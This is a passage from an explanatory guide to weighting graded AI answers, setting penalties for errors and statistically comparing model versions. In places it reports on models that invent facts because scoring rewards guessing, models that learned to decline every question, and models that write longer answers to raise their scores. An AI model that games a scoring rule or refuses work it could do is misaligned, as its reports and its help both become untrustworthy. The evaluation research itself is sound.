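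*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama invented descriptions for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama declined much more often. Llama therefore gets the higher score with any weights that treat declining as better than inventing a description.

### Deriving weights from consequences

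When neither model dominates, the weights should reflect how the answers affect the people who use them. Suppose a model drafts replies for a company's customer support staff. A high draft saves 10 minutes and a flawed one saves 5. An irrelevant draft wastes 1 minute, and an incorrect one wastes 30 because the customer complains and somebody has to sort it out. Dividing by 10 gives weights of 1, 0.5, −0.1 and −3. These numbers are rough, but staff can discuss them more productively in minutes than in points.

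Weights also determine when a model should answer. Say that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Turning this around, an evaluator who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident has to set the penalty at

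*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Answer only if confidence exceeds | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Under CRAG's penalty of 1, a model gets its best expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold is reasonable for film trivia but too low for drug doses.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose that benchmarks use this formula to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. (The paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.) They argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests give zero for both abstentions and wrong answers, so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model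 does best when it is high and a bold model does best when it is low, so neither is better in general.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree and abstains if they don't. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

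| Model | No penalty, rules unstated | Penalty of 1, rules unstated | No penalty, rules stated | Penalty of 1, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

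The safeguard lowered every model's plain accuracy when the rules were unstated, so a developer who looked only at that score would drop it. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, whether or not the question stated the rules. Stating the rules also raised all four models' scores at that penalty without the safeguard. The gains in the "no penalty, rules stated" column are less informative because the safeguard there was a different procedure, which picked the better of two answers and never abstained.

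Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at stated penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so they were overconfident.

### Objections to the confidence penalty

Kalai and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a test with stated penalties doesn't resemble normal use. The right penalty also depends on the question, because an invented load limit for a lift is worse than an invented meaning for an acronym. And a scheme with only right, wrong and "I don't know" can't account for errors of different sizes or for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

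The four grades deal with part of the last problem, since smaller errors can be graded as flawed. They don't help with hedging unless the rubric includes a rule for it. A sensible rule is to grade a hedged guess by its main claim and mark it as hedged, so that the evaluator can apply a smaller penalty if the claim is wrong.

A practical objection is that a model can get a respectable score by declining every question. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, scores a right answer 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 tested, because only three scored above zero (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The low scores mainly reflected how often models guessed wrongly on hard questions. By September 2026, the best score had risen from 4.8 to 44, according to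 Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, so a model that always abstained would no longer rank near the top.

An abstention can also have a cost of its own. In the customer support example, an irrelevant draft is worth −0.1, and a draft that only declines would waste about the same minute. The general rule for when to answer is

*t* = (weight of abstention − weight of incorrect) / (weight of high − weight of incorrect).

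With the support weights, *t* is (−0.1 + 3) / (1 + 3), or 72.5%. It would be 75% if abstaining scored 0. Adding the same number to every weight, or multiplying every weight by the same positive number, leaves *t* unchanged, so Kalai and colleagues can replace the penalty for errors with a reward for abstaining. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error sets the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3.

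### How much a flawed answer is worth

This threshold doesn't determine how much a flawed answer should count, and published schemes choose very different values. The olympiad scheme in the previous section, which awards 7, 6, 1 or 0 points, gives an almost correct proof 86% of full marks, while CRAG gives an "acceptable" answer 50%. Part of this difference comes from CRAG's penalty for incorrect answers. Rescaling both schemes to run from 0 to 1 raises "acceptable" to 0.75, closer to the olympiad scheme's 0.86.

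The olympiad weights make sense for proofs. The two middle grades are 5 points apart because a proof that has the main idea and only a small gap is nearly finished, and another mathematician could fill the gap in minutes, while partial progress leaves most of the work to do. In the faulty proofs that Ospanov and colleagues wrote to test judges, errors in a fundamental step lost more points because they tend to undermine the steps that follow.

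A flawed answer is more worrying when the reader can't find the fault. If a lawyer's assistant has to check every citation because one in ten is wrong, a flawed answer may save little time. A useful comparison is how long the intended reader would take to repair a typical flawed answer versus writing a good one from scratch.

Suppose model A gives 60% high and 40% incorrect answers, while model B gives 40% high, 30% flawed and 30% incorrect. With no penalty for incorrect answers, A scores 60. B scores 55 if a flawed answer is worth 0.5 of a high one, and about 66 if it is worth 6/7. B scores higher than A when a flawed answer is worth more than two thirds of a high one.

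An olympiad jury also gives a wrong proof the same 0 points as a blank page, so guessing carries no penalty. This does little harm in a competition, where nobody will rely on the proof. An evaluator who used the same scale for medical advice would also leave guessing unpenalized, even though people might rely on the answers.

### Penalties in current benchmarks

AA-Omniscience is the closest current relative of CRAG. Its formula is

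index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

An LLM judge also identifies partly correct answers, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8, but these earn 0, the same as an abstention. The weights for high, flawed, irrelevant and incorrect answers are therefore 1, 0, 0 and −1. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, but don't state the size of the penalty.

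The penalty changed the ranking in the original test. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. This puts its index at about −10, while Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8.

Jackson and colleagues call that 81% the hallucination rate, the number of errors divided by the number of answers that aren't fully correct. This rate is easy to misuse. In September 2026, the model with the lowest rate, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly everything it didn't know.

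Averaging this rate with accuracy can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of its Intelligence Index v5, a composite of several benchmarks, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination". Suppose non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 670 of 1,000 questions right and 240 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 240/330, or 72.7%. If it then correctly answers ten questions it had declined, the rate rises to 240/320, or 75%. The extra accuracy adds 0.10 points to the composite, but the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.11. The loss is tiny, but additional correct answers shouldn't lower the score at all. A weighted sum of shares avoids this problem because its denominator is always the total number of questions.

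HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, gives points for separate criteria instead of one grade per answer. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. A model's score is the sum of points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive ones. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a question about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop. The answer earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It didn't tell the user to call for emergency help, so it missed 10 points and lost another 10. It also missed 8 points by leaving out the dose of a drug. The total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25 possible points, or −12%.

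Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero, so the dangerous answer counts the same as an empty reply. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical models, leaves individual scores negative and raises only the final average to zero if necessary. Suppose one model scores −60% and 100% on two questions and another scores 20% on both. Both average 20% if negative scores stand, but raising each negative score to zero lifts the first model's average to 50%. This favours the more erratic model, which seems wrong in medicine.

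Newer benchmarks handle serious errors in several ways:

| Benchmark | Treatment of serious errors |
|---|---|
| *EvidenceAgentBench* | A made-up citation costs 6 points, more than the 5 for getting an effect's direction and size right, but no answer scores below zero |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Any safety-critical error sets the answer's score to zero |
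| *Beyond Fluency* | Penalties can push an answer's score below zero |

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that summarise clinical studies. Its large penalties are deliberate, but they are still one author's draft, which physicians are reviewing. The veto in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is simple and hard to dispute, though a single misjudged error can void a good answer's score. An evaluator using the four grades can get the same effect by grading every answer with a severe risk as incorrect. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, allows negative scores on the grounds that a wrong answer with invented details misleads people. That is the most consistent approach for anyone who believes some answers are worse than none.

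### What each choice encourages

Developers use scores to choose between versions of a model and sometimes to train it, so poorly chosen weights for the grades can affect how models behave.

| Choice of weights | What a model can gain from |
|---|---|
| Abstentions and errors both worth 0 | Guessing on every question |
| Large penalty for errors, none for irrelevant answers | Changing the subject when unsure |
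| Abstentions worth far more than errors | Declining anything difficult |
| Flawed worth almost as much as high | Leaving small errors in place |
| Flawed worth far less than high | Leaving out any detail that might be wrong |
| Points for every criterion met | Writing longer answers |

*KARL* (2026), a study of training methods, observed two of these effects directly. Models rewarded only for right answers became accurate but stopped abstaining. Models given an intermediate reward for abstaining abstained more, but their accuracy fell well below that of the untrained model. Some training runs quickly produced a model that declined every question. The study's own method, which adapts the reward to what the model knows, kept most of the gain in accuracy while preserving more abstentions. A fixed penalty that scores finished models fairly can therefore still be a poor reward for training.

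Finished models can also be too cautious. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. A user with a search engine might not mind, but for many purposes a model that helps half the time isn't much use.

HealthBench creates an incentive to write more, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Later scoring rules therefore correct for length. HealthBench Professional, a version based on clinicians' work, subtracts about 1.5 percentage points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a bonus. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a steeper correction to the hardest HealthBench questions.

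| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 |

After the correction for length, KMed-31B falls from first place to last. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *MeditronFO*, extra medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points but also made its answers over 50% longer. After the correction, the gain was 4.6 points.

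Developers then optimize for the correction itself. In *MDIA* (2026), developers told a diagnostic system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789. They chose that length because of the scoring rule, not because of a study of what users need, though users may well prefer the shorter answers. The four grades avoid this problem because adding a paragraph to an answer that is already high can't improve its grade and might introduce a fault.

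The weight of irrelevant answers needs more care. If they score the same as abstentions and much higher than errors, a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by discussing a related topic. CRAG removes that incentive by counting irrelevant answers as incorrect, so a digression loses 1 point and "I don't know" loses none. The drawback is that a harmless remark about the Moon's phases gets the same penalty as a dangerous drug dose.

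For most purposes, the best compromise is probably to score abstentions separately from digressions, using the mark in the rubric. An abstention could earn 0, a true digression slightly less, such as −0.2, and an incorrect answer −1 or below. Abstentions should score higher than incorrect answers even for expert readers, who may prefer an incorrect answer to a digression. Otherwise the confidence threshold *t* would be zero or negative, and a model would never have a reason to admit that it doesn't know.

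### Rewarding stated confidence

An evaluator who can't settle on one threshold can ask each model to state its confidence and then average over all thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a training reward in this way. Suppose a model states confidence *p*. For each threshold *t* below *p* it answers and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each threshold above *p* it abstains and earns *t*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and then shifting and stretching the result, gives

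- 1 − (1 − *p*)² points for a right answer
- −*p*² points for a wrong one.

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 60% confidence, the scores are 0.84 and −0.36. A model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right.

The Decision Score that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in November is similar. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 100, above 50 if it is right and below 50 if it is wrong, and the model's confidence moves the score within each half. This suits questions with a single right answer. It works less well for long free-text answers, because a model may be sure of its main claim but unsure of a detail, and one number can't represent both.

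### Averaging an ordinal scale

A more basic objection is that nobody should average the grades at all. They are at best an ordinal scale, and their definitions don't make a flawed answer half as good as a high one. Other weights in the same order would fit the grades equally well but can reverse a ranking, as with ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG. On this view, the score depends partly on the evaluator's preferences.

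The usual reply is that the weights represent how much each outcome is worth to somebody, not the distances between answers. That person can find the weights by comparing a certain flawed answer with a gamble that gives a high answer with probability *q* and an incorrect one otherwise. If they have no preference between the two at *q* = 0.8, a flawed answer is worth 0.8 to them on a scale where incorrect is 0 and high is 1. Averaging these weights over the model's answers gives the expected value of asking it a question, which is meaningful even though the grades aren't equally spaced.

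This reply seems right, but it limits what a score can show. Two users with different values of *q* can correctly rank the same models differently. The average also assumes that good answers make up for bad ones at a fixed rate. That holds when benefits and harms are both measured in minutes of staff time, but hundreds of good recipes may not make up for one case of food poisoning.

Methods that avoid weights also have problems. The median grade uses only the order of the grades, but all five CRAG systems gave perfect answers more than half the time, so they all have the same median. Another method is to draw one answer at random from each system and compare their grades. ChatGPT Plus would win 33.7% of such draws against Meta SG and lose 29.2%. But this method counts a loss by one grade the same as a loss by three, so when the rival's answer is perfect, an invented answer counts against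 a system no more than a small slip does. Treating the two errors as equal is also a judgement about value, and it is less visible than a table of weights.

An evaluator should therefore choose the weights before seeing any results, explain the choice and publish the four shares so that others can apply their own weights. For a close pair, reporting the error penalty at which the ranking reverses also helps. For example, the report could say that Meta SG wins if an error loses more than about as many points as a right answer earns. A hospital and a quiz app could each use that threshold to choose a system, which they couldn't do if the report gave only a score of 41 for both.

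## Comparing two versions of a model

Comparing grades can show whether a new version of a model answers better than the old one, provided that only the model changed. Different questions, different settings or a stricter grader can each move the score as much as a real improvement would.

### The design of the comparison

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix the questions, the rubric and the weights before either version answers.
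2. Have both versions answer every question afresh, with the same instructions, tools and settings.
3. Remove anything that reveals the version, and shuffle all the answers together.
4. Have the same graders, or one unchanged LLM judge, grade everything in a single round.
5. Match the two grades for each question and analyse the pairs.

Giving both versions the same questions ensures that neither gets an easier set. Shuffling their answers together before grading matters because a human grader's standards can change over time. A grader who becomes stricter over three weeks treats both versions alike if their answers are mixed, but penalises the new version if its answers come last.

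The settings used in a test can affect the scores as much as the questions do. Epstein had to test three Claude models through a different service, which couldn't enforce the answer format and didn't record whether the models had tools. He lists their scores separately because the service might explain part of any difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against getting steadier scores by lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A lower temperature changes how the model behaves, so the results may no longer reflect what users get.

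If the old version is no longer available, the evaluator can put its stored answers into the new grading round, as long as the settings were the same.

### Why old grades can't be reused

Grading only the new answers and comparing them with last year's grades would halve the work, though a difference between graders could then change the score even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose last year's grader marked 25% of answers flawed, and this year's grader would mark one in five of those high. With weights of 1 for high, 0.5 for flawed, 0 for irrelevant and −1 for incorrect, the change of grader alone raises the score by 0.025.

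Using a different grader for each version distorts comparisons of individual answers more than comparisons of totals. In the earlier example of 200 double-graded answers, the two graders gave almost the same totals but disagreed on 63 answers. If one had graded the old version and the other the new one, 63 answers would seem to have changed even if both versions had written the same text.

LLM judges have the same problem when their providers upgrade them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three pairs of successive open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote a specific review of each proposal but gave 93% the same score, so 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Adjusting the old scores with a formula corrected the averages but left almost all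 the differences on individual proposals. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy in nine comparisons of successive MiniMax judges.

An evaluator who monitors a product continuously can't regrade everything each time, but can have the judge regrade a fixed set of human-graded answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this check with a real change of judge version. The check detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. It shows when old grades have become unusable, but doesn't repair them.

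### A transition table for 200 questions

A transition table counts the questions for each combination of the old version's grade and the new version's grade. Here are invented results for 200 questions.

| Old version | New: high | New: flawed | New: irrelevant | New: incorrect | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 92 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 110 |
| Flawed | 24 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 8 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 20 |
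| Incorrect | 6 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| New total | 130 | 33 | 12 | 25 | 200 |

The share of answers graded high rises from 55% to 65%, while flawed answers fall from 25% to 16.5% and irrelevant ones from 10% to 6%. But the share graded incorrect also rises, from 10% to 12.5%. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, the old version scores 0.55 + 0.125 − 0.10 = 0.575, and the new one scores 0.65 + 0.0825 − 0.125 = 0.6075.

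The new version therefore leads by 0.0325, but its lead depends on the penalty for an incorrect answer. If the penalty is *L*, the lead is

0.10 − 0.5 × 0.085 − 0.025*L* = 0.0575 − 0.025*L*,

which is zero when *L* is 2.3. With a larger penalty, the old version wins. The new version doesn't dominate the old one either, since a smaller share of its answers are at least irrelevant (87.5% against 90%).

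The table also shows that the new version makes 16 errors that the old one didn't make and avoids 11 that it did, although the total number of incorrect answers rises by only five. Eight of the new errors are on questions that the old version answered well. Users who relied on those answers will notice the change, even if the average improves.

### Could the difference be chance?

The 200 questions are a sample of everything users might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. To estimate how different, the evaluator subtracts the old score from the new one for each question. An answer that goes from flawed to high counts as +0.5, for example, and one that goes from high to incorrect counts as −2. The 200 differences have an average of 0.0325 and a standard deviation of 0.711. The standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary between samples,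 is

0.711 / √200 ≈ 0.050.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.13, so the new version could be better or worse. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a larger standard error, 0.064. Pairing reduces the error because both versions tend to do well on the same questions. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 330 questions to get the same precision.

By contrast, a sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, gives a borderline result. Grades improved for 46 answers and got worse for 28. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time. Ranking incorrect above irrelevant would change the split only slightly, to 47 and 27.

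The two tests give different results because the improvements are mostly small and the declines are often large. More than half of the improved answers went from flawed to high, which adds half a point. Half of the answers that got worse went from flawed or high to incorrect, which lowers the score by 1.5 or 2 points. The average improvement is 0.88 points and the average decline is 1.21. Both results can be right because the sign test measures whether more answers got better than got worse, while the average measures whether the gains outweigh the losses under the chosen weights.

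An evaluator can also look at one grade at a time with McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that entered the grade with the number that left it. The table below includes two such tests and a test of all four grades together.

| What the evaluator compares | Result | Probability of a result at least this extreme by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | +0.0325 | 52% |
| Improved and worsened answers | 46 and 28 | 5% |
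| Answers that became high and stopped being high | 38 and 18 | 1% |
| Answers that became incorrect and stopped being incorrect | 16 and 11 | 44% |
| All four totals | Stuart–Maxwell statistic of 11.7 | 0.9% |

The rise in high answers is probably real, but the rise in incorrect ones could easily be chance, so the break-even penalty of 2.3 is imprecise. The true change in incorrect answers could be anywhere from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 7.6. If it were a rise of 7.6 and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the old version would score higher at any penalty above about 0.8.

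Running five tests and reporting the most impressive one would be misleading, so the evaluator should choose the main test in advance.

### A test for the whole table

The Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to tables with more than two categories. It measures whether the grade totals changed by more than one would expect from the number of answers that moved. The manual page Stata's *symmetry* gives the formula

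*T* = **d**′**V**⁻¹**d**.

Here **d** lists the changes in the totals. One grade can be left out, because the changes add up to zero. For high, flawed and irrelevant, they are +20, −17 and −8. The matrix **V** describes how many answers moved:

- Each diagonal entry is a grade's old total plus its new total, minus twice the number of answers that kept that grade. For high, this is 110 + 130 − 2 × 92 = 56.
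- Each other entry is minus the number of answers that moved between two grades in either direction. For high and flawed, this is −(8 + 24) = −32.

The result is 11.7. With four grades, a value above 7.8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A program for this test can be checked against the worked example in Sun and Yang (2008), *Generalized McNemar's Test for Homogeneity of the Marginal Distributions*, which uses a four-category table of the eyesight of 7,477 women in each eye. The program should give 11.96.

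The test treats the grades as unordered categories, as *Extending the Stuart-Maxwell Test to Account for Ordinal Category Levels* (2021) points out. Sun and Yang note that tests which use the order can be much better at detecting a difference. For the four grades, though, ignoring the order is partly an advantage, because you don't have to decide where irrelevant ranks. But the test can't show whether the new version is better. It suits comparisons in which no outcome is always best. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) used it to compare how often three models made a clinical decision, asked for more information or deferred, and found clear differences between every pair.

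The paired bootstrap is the most flexible method because the same program can produce an interval for any figure, including the break-even penalty. The program draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each question's two grades together. It calculates the difference between the versions, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 repetitions. For the invented table, the interval for the score would be close to the −0.07 to +0.13 above.

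A model that misreads a document may get every question about it wrong, so the bootstrap should draw whole documents instead of single questions. Miller gives the example of a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, but the correct figure is 1.62.

### How many questions are enough

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* with a test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

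*n* = 7.85 × variance of the paired differences / *δ*².

The variance in the invented table is 0.711², or about 0.505.

| True difference in score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 1,600 |
| 0.0325 | 3,750 |
| 0.02 | 9,900 |

So 200 questions are enough to detect a large improvement but far too few to detect the one in the example. Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed. Confirming a rise in incorrect answers from 10% to 12.5% would take about 1,700 questions, if the versions differed as often as they do in the table.

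A developer may only want to show that a cheaper version is no worse. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove this, because a small test can miss a real decline. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for showing that two models are equal within a margin *m*:

*n* = 6.18 × *p* / *m*²,

where *p* is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. The difficulty of the test matters only through this share. In the invented table, exactly one version was incorrect on 27 of 200 questions, or 13.5%. Showing that the two error rates are within 2 percentage points of each other would therefore take about 2,100 questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) makes no claim of equality from the 77 questions of an official law school admission test for this reason, and uses a set of 1,037 instead. By the formula above, even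 that is enough only if the models differ on no more than about 7% of the questions.

Grading several answers per question also makes the score more precise, but the gain is limited. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Grading the same total number of answers, but with one answer to each of 1,980 questions, would lower it to about 4.2. Adding questions is therefore better than grading more answers per question, unless writing reference answers is much more expensive than grading.

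### Answers that flip while the average stands still

A model's average score can stay the same while its answers to individual questions change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Robustness* by putting about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant, made-up words before test questions. Eight models answered each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without it. The table shows results for five of them on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

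| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, but gains on other questions kept its average unchanged. Random variation alone would produce some apparent change, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated how much by comparing answers given without the extra text to one another, and subtracted that amount from the last two columns. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's average change per question from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

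The models didn't change in this experiment, so it doesn't measure the effect of an update. But it shows how much an average can hide, and why both versions need identical prompts. Even ten tokens of meaningless text changed some answers, so a few stray words may be enough to spoil the comparison. The affected questions also differed between models, so an evaluator can't use one list of fragile questions for every version.

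An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still cause negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models that raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. All five caused negative flips. On a set of short programming tasks, each new version failed between 17 and 40 tasks that the old version had solved.

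Sheng and Lu hoped to predict these flips, so that a developer could send risky requests to a person or back to the old version. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. The new version's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions but less useful for programming. Only one of three trials that sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version produced a clear net gain, because the old version also fails some questions that the new one gets right. For now, a developer has to find regressions by testing.

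*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two older models with their successors, counting the questions on which each successor did better and those on which it did worse. Each model answered 2,000 questions ten times. Llama's average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably worse. Qwen's rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% improved and 12.7% worse. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, while both improved in the other subjects tested. Evaluators should break results down by subject, because a law firm that upgraded based on Qwen's average would have got a model that was worse at law.

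### Telling a regression from random variation

A model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose its answer is graded high 70% of the time and incorrect 30% of the time. If an evaluator asks the question twice and treats the replies as coming from an old and a new version, the answer will seem to get worse 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and to improve another 21% of the time. The transition table will show a change for 42% of such questions, even though the model is the same.

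The best way to estimate random variation is to have the old version answer every question twice and grade both sets in the same shuffled round. Suppose this produces 60 changed grades, about half of them in each direction. Most of the 74 changes in the invented table would then be random variation in the answers or the grading. The imbalance between 46 improvements and 28 declines would still need an explanation, because random variation favours neither direction. The amount of random variation will depend on the task. Two identical runs of one model on AusClinBench disagreed on only 2.8% of results, at temperature 0 and with exact scoring by a program.

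Unlike a comparison of totals, a list of individual regressions doesn't allow for this variation. Cacioli compared single answers from the two Llama versions with the results of ten answers each. The single answers showed 329 changes, 83 of which weren't reliable, and missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes.

Even ten answers from each version leave doubt about questions of medium difficulty. Cacioli's method in effect counts a question as changed if one version gets at least two more of its ten answers right than the other. If both versions have a 50% chance of being right, a gap that large occurs by chance about half the time, and only a gap of five or more occurs less than 5% of the time. Some of the changes that Cacioli's method counts as reliable are therefore probably noise. Most of Qwen's aren't, because the number of right answers changed by nine or ten on half of its changed questions.

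Asking every question ten times is expensive when people grade the answers. Rechecking only the questions that seem to have got worse is cheaper. In the invented table, the new version made 16 new errors. Getting ten fresh answers from each version to those 16 questions means grading 320 answers, compared with 4,000 for the full set. The evaluator should exclude the original answers from this comparison because they were used to choose the questions. If the old version gives nine good answers out of ten to a question and the new version gives two, the regression is real and a developer can investigate it. This method won't find regressions that the first round missed.

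### What can still mislead

Even in a carefully designed comparison, the two versions may differ in ways that affect the grades but are unrelated to what the developer wanted to measure, such as the length of their answers. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) examines why longer answers tend to be less accurate. One possible reason is that a model gives its most reliable facts first and then adds less reliable details. Length also matters if the rate of faults stays constant. Suppose each 100 words carry a 4% chance of a fault that matters. A 300-word answer then has a 12% chance of containing one, and a 600-word answer has a 22% chance. A version that writes twice as much could therefore be graded flawed more often even if its knowledge is no worse. The evaluator should report the average answer length for both versions and, if it has changed a lot, repeat part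 of the test with the same word limit for both.

New formatting, such as a bold summary at the start of every answer, can show graders which version wrote an answer unless the evaluator removes it. To check, the evaluator can ask graders to guess the version for a sample of answers. If they're right much more than half the time, the grading wasn't blind.

A model that abstains more often can appear to know more. In Epstein's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave wrong answers without warning less often than ten models with higher accuracy, partly because it declined 20.4% of the questions. A transition table should give abstentions their own row and column, because the total number of abstentions doesn't show whether they replaced incorrect answers, which is an improvement, or answers graded high, which is a loss.

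Leaked questions are harder to detect. If the test questions were online when the developer collected training data, the new version may have memorised the answers. Epstein published 30 questions and kept 112 private. The models scored 3.8 points lower on the public ones on average. This gives no sign of a leak but doesn't rule one out, because the public questions may be harder. Comparing the new version's gains over the old one on each set can get around this problem. If it gains eight points on the public questions and one on the private ones, a leak is a likely explanation.

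When both versions are very good, they may make too few errors to compare. If the versions differ in correctness on only five questions, even a result of five to nothing would happen by chance 6% of the time. It takes at least six such questions, all in the same version's favour, to get below 5%. The usual error bars also fail here, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A model with no errors on 200 questions gets a standard error of zero, although its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The remedy is to use harder questions, or many more of them. Epstein estimates that about 350 questions would be needed to show that a model scoring 92.7% falls short of a 95% standard.

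Developers who test many versions can also mistake chance differences for real ones. If ten new versions are no better or worse than the old one and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the questions. Checking a test repeatedly while it is running causes the same problem. In Li's experiments, a standard test repeated after every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% of the cases where nothing had changed. A developer who picks the best of several versions should test it again on fresh questions, because its first score was probably due in part to luck.

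### What to publish

A published comparison should include:

- the number of questions and the four shares for each version, with abstentions and harmful answers counted separately
- the transition table, and a breakdown by subject if the questions cover several
- the difference in score with its confidence interval, and the numbers of answers that improved and got worse
- the graders' agreement on each grade and, if an LLM judge did the grading, its error rates for each version
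- the weights, when the evaluator chose them, and the result under other weights
- the rubric, prompts, settings, average answer lengths and exact versions of the models and the judge

For the invented table, the results under other weights would look like this:

| Weights for high, flawed, irrelevant, incorrect | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
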